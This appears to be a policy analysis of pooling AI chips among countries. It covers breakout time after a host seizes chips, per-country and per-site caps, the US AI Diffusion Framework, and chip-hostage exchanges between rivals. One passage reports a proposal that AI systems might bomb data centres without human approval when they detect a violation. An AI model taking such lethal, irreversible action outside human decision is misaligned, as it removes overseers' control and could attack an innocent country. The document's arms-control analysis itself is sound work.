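Whether half the chips is too many for one host depends on what the host could do with them before anyone stopped it. The worst case is a "decisive strategic advantage", which Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) defines as a lead large enough for complete world domination. Forethought thinks the first project to build superintelligence might gain one unless others quickly restrained it. Inspectors could not measure such a lead in advance, so an agreement needs a test that negotiators can calculate from things inspectors can count, such as chips and days. The two obvious tests can lead to opposite conclusions.

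### The absolute and relative tests

Under the absolute test, a seizure is decisive if breakout time is shorter than response time, whatever the host's share of the pool. Breakout time runs from the seizure to the completion of a forbidden training run. Response time is how long other states need to detect the seizure, decide what to do and act effectively.

Under the relative test, a seizure is decisive if it leaves the seizing state with more usable compute than the states that would oppose it. Usable compute includes chips that a side has outside the pool, but not chips that it can't switch on or reach over the network.

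Suppose other states need 30 days to respond, and the run they fear takes 10^26 FLOP. In a pool of ten million H100-equivalents, a host with only 1% could finish that run in 29 days, under the round-number assumption used earlier. The seizure would be decisive on the absolute test, even though the other hosts would have 99 times as many chips. In a pool of 20,000, a seizure by a host with 60% would be decisive on the relative test, because that host would have more chips than all the others together. But the run would take it about eight months, giving the others plenty of time to respond.

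The absolute test suits governments that share Scher and colleagues' fear of any superintelligence built hastily. For governments that mainly fear domination by a rival, the relative test is the right one. Governments that worry about both need a distribution that passes both tests.

### How long a breakout would take

Breakout time follows from the size of the run and the speed of the chips:

T = C / (N × p × u)

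This is the earlier formula for a run of C FLOP, where N is now the number of chips the host has seized, p is the peak speed of each chip and u is the utilisation. The table keeps the round values of 10^15 operations per second for p and 40% for u.

| Size of run (FLOP) | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^26 | 290 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
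| 5 × 10^26 | 4 years | 145 days | 14.5 days |
| 10^27 | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |

The smallest run in the table, 10^24 FLOP, is the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A host with 100,000 chips could exceed it overnight, faster than any plausible response. Taken literally, the absolute test would make almost any large data centre too dangerous to leave in one country.

But a run just above that ceiling would not in itself be a disaster, because developers have already completed larger ones. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They set the ceiling low because nobody knows how large a run must be to produce something dangerous. For the absolute test, C should therefore be the smallest run that governments consider dangerous, which may be much larger than the smallest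 run the agreement forbids. Any gap between the two gives other states time to respond.

The largest known training runs offer a rough guide to C. Around late 2025, Epoch AI put them at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the biggest runs of 2026 are probably larger. Companies disclose little about their training, and Scher and colleagues note that confident estimates exist for only some models. If the true danger point were ten times higher or lower than a government assumed, its estimate of the breakout time would be wrong by the same factor.

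The formula also assumes that ten times as many chips finish in a tenth of the time. This is reasonable for a single run with a settled design, as long as the chips can work together. But a government trying to build superintelligence would probably need many experiments, and some would have to wait for the results of others. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a deal between the United States and China called Plan A. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the group estimates that ten times the compute would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times faster. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause in AI development, assumes that the same increase would speed up research only about threefold.

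Both figures suggest that dispersal lengthens breakout time less than the formula implies, though neither is a measurement. Under the formula, halving a host's chips doubles its breakout time. If the AI Futures Project is right, halving them adds only about 60% to it, and on Gan's assumption about 40%.

### What could slow the host down or speed it up

A host that lacked engineers, passwords, training data or enough electricity would need some time after the seizure before it could use the chips. This delay adds to T, but negotiators would be unwise to count on a long one, because a government that planned the seizure could have prepared in advance.

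Other problems would slow the run itself. If other states remotely disabled half the chips, N would fall by half and T would double. A shortage of spare parts would also reduce N, but gradually, as chips and cables failed. Inexperienced engineers might achieve 20% utilisation instead of 40%, which would also double T. A host that started with 100,000 chips, lost half of them to a remote shutdown and ran the rest at 20% utilisation would need 580 days instead of 145 for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

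The host could also start with part of the work already done. If the pool was 80% of the way through a large run that the agreement permitted, a host that seized the chips and the unfinished model would have only 29 of those 145 days left. If it stole the weights of a finished model, it might need no large training run at all. An attack partway through would not necessarily destroy the host's progress, because, as Forethought points out, the host could keep copying its weights and algorithms elsewhere.

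Better algorithms reduce C, and Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that it falls threefold each year. After two years at that rate, a host with 100,000 chips could match the 145-day run in 16 days. If C only halved each year, the host would need 36 days.

An average rate can also hide sudden jumps. The same researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations required by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at once. Scher and colleagues want to ban much of the research that leads to such advances. Plan A would let companies continue this research but require them to publish their algorithms, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. Forethought worries that a state that broke the deal could adopt all the banned techniques almost immediately. Other states' estimate of C would then be based on algorithms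 the host no longer used.

The number of chips will probably grow too. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months. If a host's share of the pool grew that fast while algorithms improved threefold a year, its breakout time would fall by a factor of 12 each year, so 145 days would become 12 after one year. Gan finds a similar effect during the model's pause, when both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. A country that starts six months behind would at first need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years of pause it would need less than six months, although the visible gap between the countries had not changed.

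### How long other states would take to respond

Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, the nuclear arms reduction treaty then under negotiation. The assessment separated collecting information, judging how serious any cheating was, and having timely countermeasures available. The response to the seizure of a data centre can usefully be divided into detection, attribution, decision and action, but there are no good measurements of how long any of these would take.

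Other states could detect an open seizure within hours, because inspectors would report that soldiers had thrown them out. Hidden misuse of the chips could go unnoticed for much longer. In Gan's main example, the least monitoring that would deter a government from cheating has only a 32% chance of catching it within a year, and the average time to discovery is about 31 months. In the model, a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Although its inputs are illustrative, the example shows why deterring a rational government is much easier than guaranteeing that nobody breaks out.

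Attribution would take some work even when the chips are in a known building, because other states would want to know whether the government had ordered the seizure or lost control of an army unit, and whether the chips were training a forbidden model or just running chatbots. The five days that the MIRI draft gives an accused state to explain itself would fall in this stage.

The decision to respond could take longest. Forethought considers this decision the most worrying part of Plan A, under which the United States and China could each destroy the other's data centres if the deal broke down. The economic cost of doing so would be certain, enormous and immediate, and the leaders who had to accept it might not be the ones who signed the agreement. If AI were progressing very fast by then, a few days of deliberation could be fatal. In October 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade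 of Cuba six days after seeing photographs of Soviet missiles there, and he had far fewer governments to consult than an international agency would.

Clear rules would help, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the deal contains no decision procedures. Forethought suggests that, as the amount of computing grows, highly reliable AI systems might bomb data centres without human approval if they detected a violation. This would nearly eliminate the decision time, but the systems might attack a country that had done nothing wrong.

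There is a little evidence that attacks can disrupt data centres. On 1 March 2026, Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged another in Bahrain. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) reports that regional outages followed, and describes large data centres as vulnerable to cheap long-range drones. But the sites hit were commercial buildings, and a host that expected an attack would defend its site. Forethought imagines such a host disrupting its enemies' military operations, flying in troops and secretly disabling any off switch in the chips.

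*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that if data centres are far from the opposing country, a war over them is more likely, the owner is more likely to seize and hold them, and the opponent may not bother to attack. Slower forms of pressure might not work in time. For example, other states could refuse to sell the host parts for making chips, but this would do little to stop it using the chips it already had.

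An optimistic guess for the time from the first alarm to effective action against an open seizure is one or two weeks, and a pessimistic one is several months. A response in 30 days would be too slow to stop a host with a million chips from completing a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but it would easily stop a host with 100,000. Once governments have chosen a response time and the size of run they consider dangerous, they can use the same formula to set a limit on the number of chips per country.

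### Who has more chips after a seizure

The result of the relative test depends heavily on whether the other states would work together. If they all combined their chips, the host would be ahead only if it held more than half of all usable chips. If each acted alone, the host would need only more chips than the next largest holder.

Suppose five hosts have 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the chips. If the largest host seized its chips, it would have more than any single rival, but the second and third together would have 45%, enough to overtake it. This protection depends on the rivals' willingness to share chips, engineers and results during a crisis, and some of them might side with the seizing host instead.

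Any count of the two sides' chips must also allow for what a conflict would destroy. Under Plan A, according to Forethought, the United States would have 35% of the world's computing in 2040, China 20% and everyone else 45%, so no country would have a majority. But each would also keep some chips in "cold storage", a reserve for use if the deal collapsed, and the United States would have 80% of that reserve. If the two sides destroyed everything else, the United States would have four times as much computing as the rest of the world combined.

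The relative test as stated leaves out the host's head start. If other states begin their own run r days after the seizure, the host still finishes first when

C / (N_host × p × u) < r + C / (N_others × p × u)

with all times in the same unit. Take a host with 100,000 chips, opponents with 300,000 between them, and a delay of 30 days. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the host finishes in 29 days and the others in about 40, so the host wins with a quarter of the chips. For a run of 5 × 10^26, it needs 145 days and the others only 78. Having more chips protects the opponents in a long race but may not in a short one.

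Chips are also an imperfect guide to who has the better AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so equal numbers of chips would not give the two countries equally good AI. A country can also overtake its rival without winning. In Gan's model, a country that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes its rival's frozen position after a year. But if the rival waits until the pause ends and then restarts, it still reaches the final milestone first, because its research is much faster. The cheating is decisive only if the temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a war.

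### Three cases that strain the tests

A host might seize the chips only to run existing models at scale. It would have no forbidden training run to finish, so the seizure could never be decisive on the absolute test. But the host could put a huge number of AI workers on hacking, weapons design or research into better algorithms, and the benefits would begin on the first day. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, an agreement would have to control inference as well as training. The relative test is more useful here, because a host with most of the chips could run more copies than its opponents. To use the absolute test, negotiators would have to replace C with the amount of inference needed to do some specific harm, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

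A host might instead want only to deny the chips to others. Suppose country A hosts 100,000 chips that country B uses over the network. A also has 80,000 chips of its own, and B has 60,000. Before the seizure, B can use 160,000 chips to A's 80,000. If A cuts the cables, B is left with 60,000, and A is ahead without running any of the seized chips. The absolute test would again miss this. B could build replacements, but Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt site would take 12. Spreading the 100,000 chips over several hosts would help more, since A could then cut off only the ones it hosts.

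The hardest case is a host with secret chips. Under Plan A, the United States would aim to be confident that it could audit the locations of at least 98.5% of China's chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, so up to 1.5% could still be elsewhere. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* reports a Plan A team member's median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing. That share of today's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips would be about 100,000 chips.

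Secret chips would increase the host's total on both tests and let it start a run before the seizure. Suppose the host began a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 secret chips, then seized 900,000 pooled chips after 100 days. If it could move the run to all one million chips without much delay, the remaining work would take four and a half days. Inspectors who had counted only the pooled chips would have expected the run to take 16 days from the seizure.

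Tighter rules for small unmonitored clusters could make it harder to secretly link many of them to train one model. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers a developer who tries this. Limiting each cluster's memory as well as its processing power would nearly double the developer's costs and require five times as many clusters, which would be harder to hide.

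## Setting limits per country and per site

A country cap limits how much of the pool one host state can hold, and a site cap limits how much can stand in one facility. The breakout formula gives a country cap directly. Instead of asking how long a given number of chips would take, negotiators can settle how long other states need to respond and solve for the number of chips:

N = C / (p × u × R)

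C is the smallest training run that governments consider dangerous, R is the response time in seconds, and p and u keep their earlier values of 10^15 operations per second and 40%. At these values, one chip performs about 10^21 FLOP in 30 days. The table gives the cap in H100-equivalents.

| Dangerous run (FLOP) | 7-day response | 30-day response | 90-day response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 4,100 | 1,000 | 320 |
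| 10^26 | 410,000 | 96,000 | 32,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 2.1 million | 480,000 | 160,000 |
| 10^27 | 4.1 million | 960,000 | 320,000 |

A host at the cap would finish the dangerous run just as other states were ready to stop it, so a prudent limit would be somewhat lower. Governments that could act within a week could let each host have about 13 times as many chips as governments that needed three months. Since nobody knows how fast governments would react, assuming a slow response would be safer, though it makes the pool smaller.

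N covers every chip the host could use, including those outside the pool. If a host had 150,000 private chips and inspectors thought it might have hidden another 100,000, a limit of 480,000 would leave room for only 230,000 pooled ones. Even that might be too many if the hidden chips had already been running before the seizure.

Halving the cap would double the breakout time if the host had little research left to do. If it still had a lot to do, negotiators would have to cut the cap by 63% for the same delay, using the AI Futures Project's estimate of how much extra chips speed up research, or by 77% using Gan's assumption.

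### What a low ceiling rules out

Suppose governments believe that the danger begins at 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft. If responding to a seizure took 30 days, each host could have about 1,000 chips. If all 193 members of the United Nations hosted that many, the pool would contain fewer than 200,000 chips. That is less than 1% of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips, and about a ninth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

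A faster response would help little, because a host with 100,000 chips would need only seven hours. With a ceiling this low, no useful pool can pass the absolute test, however widely an agreement spreads its chips.

Dispersal could still help with the relative test, which would reassure governments that mainly fear a rival. Governments that fear any hastily built superintelligence would need another protection, such as an off switch that works even if the host resists, or a credible threat to destroy the site. The draft by Scher and colleagues in effect takes this course by relying on monitoring and enforcement.

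Spreading the chips among hosts is more feasible if a dangerous run takes much more compute. If each of the world's 20 million frontier chips counts as one H100, a pool of all of them would need at least 42 hosts if a dangerous run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 21 if it takes 10^27. But negotiators might be tempted to raise C, the compute a dangerous run is assumed to need, until the pool they wanted fit under the caps, and the caps would then no longer protect anyone.

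### Quantities, shares and multiples

An agreement could set a cap as a fixed quantity, a share of the pool, or a multiple of what the next largest host has. The table compares an example of each as circumstances change, starting from a pool of two million H100-equivalents.

| | Fixed quantity: 480,000 H100-equivalents | Share: 20% of the pool | Multiple: 1.5 times the next largest host |
|---|---|---|---|
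| **All hosts replace their chips with ones twice as fast** | A host at the limit can install only half as many | The limit doubles | The limit doubles |
| **The pool grows to ten million** | The limit stays the same, so the pool needs at least 21 hosts | The limit rises from 400,000 to two million | The limit rises with the next largest host |
| **Better algorithms cut the dangerous run to a third** | Members must lower the limit to 160,000 | The limit stays the same, and breakout time falls to a third | The limit stays the same, and breakout time falls to a third |

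Only the fixed limit follows from the absolute test. It must be set in computing capacity rather than number of chips, because a host that filled an allowance of 480,000 chips with Google's TPUv7s would have the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s. But a fixed limit does not ensure balance between hosts. If the pool totaled 600,000 H100-equivalents, one host could hold 80% of it without exceeding a limit of 480,000.

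A share cap protects the balance and adjusts automatically as the pool grows, but breakout times shrink even if the shares stay the same. Five hosts with 20% each of a pool of two million chips would each need 36 days for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the pool grew to ten million, each would need about a week. A share cap can also put hosts in breach through no fault of their own. If one of the five left the agreement, the other four would each have 25% of the remaining chips.

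Limiting each host to a multiple of what the next-largest host holds allows more concentration than it seems to, though it might appeal to rivals who mainly watch each other. If each host could hold twice as much as the next largest, five hosts could divide the pool in the proportions 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, giving the largest just over half. With a multiple of 1.5, the largest of five could hold 38%. The largest host would also have a reason to help the second largest expand, since every chip the second largest added would raise the largest host's limit.

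A fixed quantity and a share work best together, with each host subject to whichever limit is lower. Under the limits in the table, the 20% share would be lower until the pool reached 2.4 million H100-equivalents. Beyond that, the fixed quantity would be lower, and further growth would require more hosts.

### Revising the caps

A cap set as a fixed number of chips soon goes out of date. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, members should cut a cap of 480,000 chips to 160,000 after one year and about 53,000 after two. If it only halves each year, the figures are 240,000 and 120,000.

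Cuts of this size would be hard to carry out. If chips last five years and a host buys no replacements, its capacity falls by only about a fifth each year. The host would have to dismantle most of the excess or send it to other hosts. Switching the chips off and leaving them in place would not be enough, because the host could switch them back on after a seizure.

If lowering a cap required consensus, as decisions do in the MIRI draft, any host on the council could block a cut to its own holdings. An agreement could instead schedule a cut every six months and let members vote to suspend it if algorithms were improving more slowly than expected. Hosts that wanted to keep their chips would have to persuade the others. A sudden advance on the scale of the transformer could still offset two years of scheduled cuts at once, so the caps would need a safety margin.

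### What a site cap adds

A site cap guards against people who can capture a building but not a country. In most such cases, the host government would quickly try to take the building back. If its soldiers could do so within three days, and a dangerous run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the formula would allow nearly five million chips at the site. The country cap would already be much lower than that.

The site cap becomes useful when the government cannot respond, for example during a civil war. A faction that held one site with 100,000 chips would need 145 days for the same run, but only 30 if that site held the country's full allowance of 480,000. A limit of 100,000 per site would also limit the loss from a fire or a missile to 5% of a pool of two million.

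A site cap adds little protection against the host government, which could seize every site at once. If the 480,000 chips were split equally among five sites, each site would need about 150 days to complete the run alone, but together they might still finish it in about 30 days. The cap therefore helps against the host only if the sites cannot share the work, and the host controls the cables between them.

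A site cap also needs a definition of a site, or a company could build four halls side by side and keep each one just under the limit. A US export rule of November 2026 addresses a similar workaround by counting "linked data centers" together. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), these are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. That definition would be too broad for a site cap, since it could count all of a cloud company's data centres in a country as one site. A rule based on the distance between buildings would suit a site cap better.

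### The US Framework for AI Diffusion

The United States has written one rule that capped AI chips by country, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, published it in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule protected the American lead rather than pooling chips among countries. It limited what other countries could import, but placed no cap on chips in the United States and created no international inspections.

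The Bureau wanted to keep advanced chips and models from reaching China and other "countries of concern" through third countries, while letting most of the world benefit from AI. It also wanted to preserve American technological leadership, which it treated as a matter of national security. The Framework divided the world into three groups:

- Companies from the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally obtain chips in those countries without a licence if they met certain conditions.
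- China, the other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau remained under the existing strict controls.
- Every other country received a fixed allowance.

The Bureau measured the allowance in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Each country in the third group could receive 790 million TPP in 2025–27, which the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described as about 50,000 advanced chips.

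The unofficial copy of the regulation in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* shows that this limit applied to the total installed over the three years, not to each year. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count. The Bureau would normally approve licences up to the limit and refuse them above it, but a government that gave Washington certain assurances could have its limit doubled.

On the round assumption, 50,000 H100s would take more than nine months to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The allowance was therefore only about a tenth of the 30-day cap in the first table. Large operators that met the Bureau's security standards had separate allowances, so this one did not limit all the chips in a country.

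Companies based in the United States or the 18 allied countries could apply for "universal" status, which let them install up to 25% of their AI computing power outside those 19 countries, with no more than 7% in any one of the other countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Companies could instead apply for "national" status, one country at a time. That status came with an allowance that rose from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5,064 million TPP (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027.

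In its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau confirmed that chips under either status would not count towards the host country's limit. Two companies with full national allowances in 2027 could therefore have had 640,000 H100s in a country with a nominal limit of 50,000. If the host had seized them, it could have completed the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 23 days.

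The 7% limit had a similar gap because it applied to each company separately. Five American companies together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity. If each had put 7% of its capacity in the same country, that country would have hosted about 5% of the world total.

These exemptions made sense for the Bureau's purpose because a trustworthy operator reduces the risk of smuggling and can refuse dangerous customers. But it cannot stop the host's army from seizing the chips. The Framework did require approved operators to have procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips", though these would do little to stop a government.

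The national allowances were also to grow eightfold in two years, whereas a cap based on breakout time would usually have to fall as algorithms improved. The Bureau wanted to let other countries develop models "short of the frontier", so it could allow them more computing as the leading companies used more. It planned to review the allowances annually and set none beyond 2027, because it expected security needs and the industry to change.

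### Criticism and rescission

Nvidia was among the companies that opposed the Framework, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), and Morrison Foerster also mentions protests from American partners and allies. Some close allies, such as Poland, were among the capped countries. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that under the Trump administration, the Bureau itself called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would stifle American innovation.

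The complaint about complexity has some merit, even for supporters of country caps. The rule had so many separate allowances that nobody could have worked out from it how many chips a given country might eventually have. The allies' protests are a separate warning, because a pool would need the consent of the countries it capped.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the Framework. The rule was still legally in effect a year later, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by the GAO, Congress's audit office. The GAO also found that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The Bureau sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security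 News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). It formally rescinded most of the Framework on 19 November 2026. Since the Bureau never enforced the caps, they provide no evidence of how well such limits work.

### US rules at the end of 2026

The November rule mainly regulates who can use the chips. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies from China, other arms-embargoed countries or Macau. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre later starts serving such customers. Data centres already serving them when the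 rule took effect have 90 days to obtain a licence.

Some controls still depend on the country. Exports to about 40 countries already required a licence, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. The rule also abolished the special status for approved data centre operators and replaced the worldwide licence requirement that the country allowances depended on.

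In January 2026, the Bureau began to consider exports of certain AI chips to China and Macau case by case. One condition, published in the Federal Register, was that shipments of a given chip to the two destinations could not exceed 50% of its shipments to customers in the United States. This did not limit China's total stock, and the permitted quantity would rise whenever American customers bought more.

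The Bureau can enforce such a limit by refusing a licence before the chips are delivered. A monitoring body that lowered a country cap would have more difficulty, because it would have to get a government to give up chips already in its territory.

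## Rivals holding each other's chips as hostages

A cap limits what a host state could gain by seizing the chips on its territory. Another approach is to ensure the host would also lose something. Two rivals could each keep some of their AI chips in the other's country, as hostages for their own good behaviour. If one seized the chips it was hosting, the other could do the same. This might suit the United States and China, which may never trust each other enough to rely on promises, but chips are poor hostages in one important respect.

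### What makes a good hostage

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1960) looked for ways to make agreements work between parties that distrust each other and have no court to turn to. One old method was to exchange hostages. A king who had sent his daughter to live with an enemy had a strong reason not to attack him. Schelling saw nuclear deterrence as a modern version, because each superpower could kill the other's population without first capturing anyone.

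He imagined the United States sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in the Soviet Union, with each new class arriving before the last one left. The Soviets could then be fairly sure that the United States would not start a nuclear war. But he thought that if the Soviets sent their own children in return, they would find it almost impossible to convince Americans that the fear of harming those children would restrain Moscow, because an enemy can't easily tell how much a government values the hostages it gives.

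Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) applied the idea to business. Suppose a supplier must buy a machine useful only for one customer's orders. The customer can get a lower price by pledging something valuable that it will forfeit if it cancels. In Williamson's model, the customer would then lose an amount h, and the supplier would receive a fraction α of h. If the supplier is honest, α should be 1, so that the forfeit fully compensates it. But a dishonest supplier might provoke a cancellation to keep the pledge, so a low α is safer when the customer only needs to show good faith. Williamson gives the example of a king who loves two daughters equally and is wise to send the ugly one as a hostage, because the recipient would be less tempted to keep her.

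Between hostile states, the holder's temptation to take the hostage matters more than compensation. A good hostage is therefore worth a lot to its owner and little to its holder. The holder also needs a reason not to take it while the owner behaves, because otherwise the owner gains nothing by behaving.

Chips fail this test because a host can train models on them as well as the owner could. In a race, they may be worth even more to the host than to the owner, a case that Williamson's model excludes because α cannot exceed 1. If A seizes 100,000 of B's chips and uses them, B loses 100,000 and A gains 100,000, so the gap between the two countries changes by 200,000.

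### A game between two hosts

Suppose countries A and B each host chips belonging to the other. The agreement is worth 6 to each while it lasts, and each country's chips abroad are worth another 4. If either country seizes the chips it hosts, the agreement ends and the other retaliates by seizing what it can. Seized chips, if usable, are worth as much to the new holder as they were to the old owner. The first to seize also gets a head start, which is worth as much as the chips it took and lowers its rival's payoff by the same amount.

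The table compares this case with two others. In one, the chips stop working as soon as anyone seizes them. In the other, they keep working, but A's chips in B are worth only 1, while B's chips in A are still worth 4. The numbers are illustrative, and A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Equal deposits, usable | Equal deposits, disabled | Unequal deposits, usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither seizes** | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 7, 10 |
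| **A seizes first, B retaliates** | 8, 0 | 0, 0 | 8, −3 |
| **B seizes first, A retaliates** | 0, 8 | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Both seize at once** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |

**Usable chips.** If A is sure that B will not seize, A should hold back, because restraint is worth 10 and seizing only 8. If A is sure that B will seize, it should seize too, because that is worth 4 and waiting is worth nothing. In between, the decision depends on P, the probability that B will seize. A does better by seizing when

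8(1 − P) + 4P > 10(1 − P)

which is true whenever P is above one-third. A might have no designs on B's chips and still seize them because it feared that B was about to move. B faces the same calculation, so the arrangement could start the race it was supposed to prevent.

A larger head start makes this worse. If it were worth 8 instead of 4, the first country to seize would get 12, more than the 10 from restraint. Each would then want to seize even if it completely trusted the other. In this example, that happens whenever the head start is worth more than 6. If a country had enough chips to complete a dangerous training run in a few weeks, even a one-month head start could easily be worth that much.

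Schelling analysed the same kind of game for surprise attacks. He found that two governments that know the odds and calculate calmly will both strike if the basic risk of an attack is high enough, and otherwise neither will. Suspicion does not build up gradually between them. Nervous governments, however, each become more likely to strike as they grow more frightened, which frightens the other further.

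A nervous government could mistake ordinary precautions at a data centre for a seizure. If B received a bomb threat and sent soldiers to guard A's chips, A would have to decide quickly whether to believe B's explanation. Schelling thought that inspection systems should help an innocent government prove its innocence in a crisis, as well as catch a guilty one. B could show its innocence by leaving the monitoring body's staff inside the building and letting A confirm over its own network link that it still controlled the chips.

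If seized chips never work again, neither country can gain by taking them. Restraint is worth 10 to each country if both hold back, and seizing is worth nothing whatever the other does. Even an unreliable off switch would help considerably. If half the chips kept working, the first country to seize would get 4, and each would get 2 if both seized at once. A country should then seize only if it thought the chance of the other doing so was above 75%.

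**Unequal deposits.** When A has little at stake in B, it gets 7 from restraint and 8 from seizing first, so it would seize even if it trusted B not to. B has much more to lose and would prefer that neither side seize. But once B understands A's incentives, its best option is to seize first, which gets it 2 instead of the −3 it gets if A seizes first.

Disabling the chips removes this incentive but leaves A less deterred than B from other breaches. If either country could gain 8 by secretly training a forbidden model on its own chips at home, A would risk losing only 7, while B would risk losing 10 and would be better off complying.

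### What counts as an equal deposit

Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That makes a fair exchange hard to define. Suppose the United States has 75 chips and a group of rivals has 25.

If each side deposited 20 with the other and both then seized what they held, the totals would stay at 75 and 25. But the rivals would have risked 80% of their chips, and the United States only 27%. The rivals might reject this arrangement because the United States could do without 20 chips and they could not. If each side instead deposited half of its chips, the same seizures would leave each with 50. The United States would hardly agree to that, since it would lose a third of its computing power if the arrangement collapsed.

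A deposit also has to remain valuable to its owner. A state could send abroad old chips it was about to scrap, and the other side would have trouble judging how much the state valued them. The agreement would therefore have to specify how recent the deposited chips must be and require each owner to replace them regularly.

American companies may soon have valuable chips in countries that make no comparable deposit in return. In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that the agreements could place strategic American assets in a volatile region, where adversaries might want to disrupt them. The owner would therefore have to worry about neighbouring countries as well as the host. If two rivals held each other's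 chips, an attack by a third country could also upset the balance between them even if both had kept their word, and one might suspect the other of arranging it.

### Making seized chips worthless

The best remedy would be a switch inside each chip that let its owner disable it from abroad, if engineers could make one that the host couldn't bypass. The owner could use it alone, unlike a switch that needs the consent of several governments. The owner would still lose the chips, and so would still have a reason to protect them, but the host couldn't use them.

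Without such a switch, the owner could withhold something else the chips need, and there are several candidates. Schelling mentions partners in crime who divide a gun from its ammunition, or tear a treasure map in half, so that neither partner can do without the other.

- The owner could keep the management software on its own servers and require the chips to fetch a fresh authorisation every few hours. The chips would soon stop working after a seizure, but only if the host couldn't rewrite the software that checked for the authorisation.
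- It could refuse to store spare parts in the host country. This would be hard to get round, but most of the chips would keep working for months, and a large host might need only weeks.
- The site could draw its electricity from the owner's side of a border. That might work for a few neighbouring countries, but a host that planned ahead could connect the building to its own grid or bring in generators.

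These measures would be more useful together. A host might need two weeks to replace the software and one to restore the power, but if it also had few engineers who knew the system, it might not manage both at once. Any delay would add to the breakout time, unless the host had practised on similar chips of its own.

Each side would also need to trust that the other's chips were safe to approach. The United States has much more experience designing advanced AI chips than most countries, so it could probably build better off switches. Schelling compares a similar situation to two distrustful partners who share a vault and each need a private padlock on it. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. By the same reasoning, the United States should help its rival protect the chips it keeps on American soil. The rival would reasonably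 worry about a hidden way around that protection, so it would need to inspect the design and make some of the critical parts itself.

Like Williamson's dishonest supplier, a host that wanted the chips could accuse their owner of violating the agreement and claim to be confiscating them as a penalty. The monitoring body, not the host, should therefore decide whether the owner has forfeited them. Its ruling would not stop the host from taking the chips, but it would make a false accusation harder to pass off as enforcement.

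### Equal facilities and the threat of sabotage

Under the strategic balance of 1946, a country that seized the plants on its own soil would have risked losing its lead but none of its property. If rivals held some of each other's assets, a country that seized those on its soil would also lose the ones it had placed with its rival, but each country would have given the other something to steal. Two countries could combine these methods by keeping most of their chips at home and exchanging a small number.

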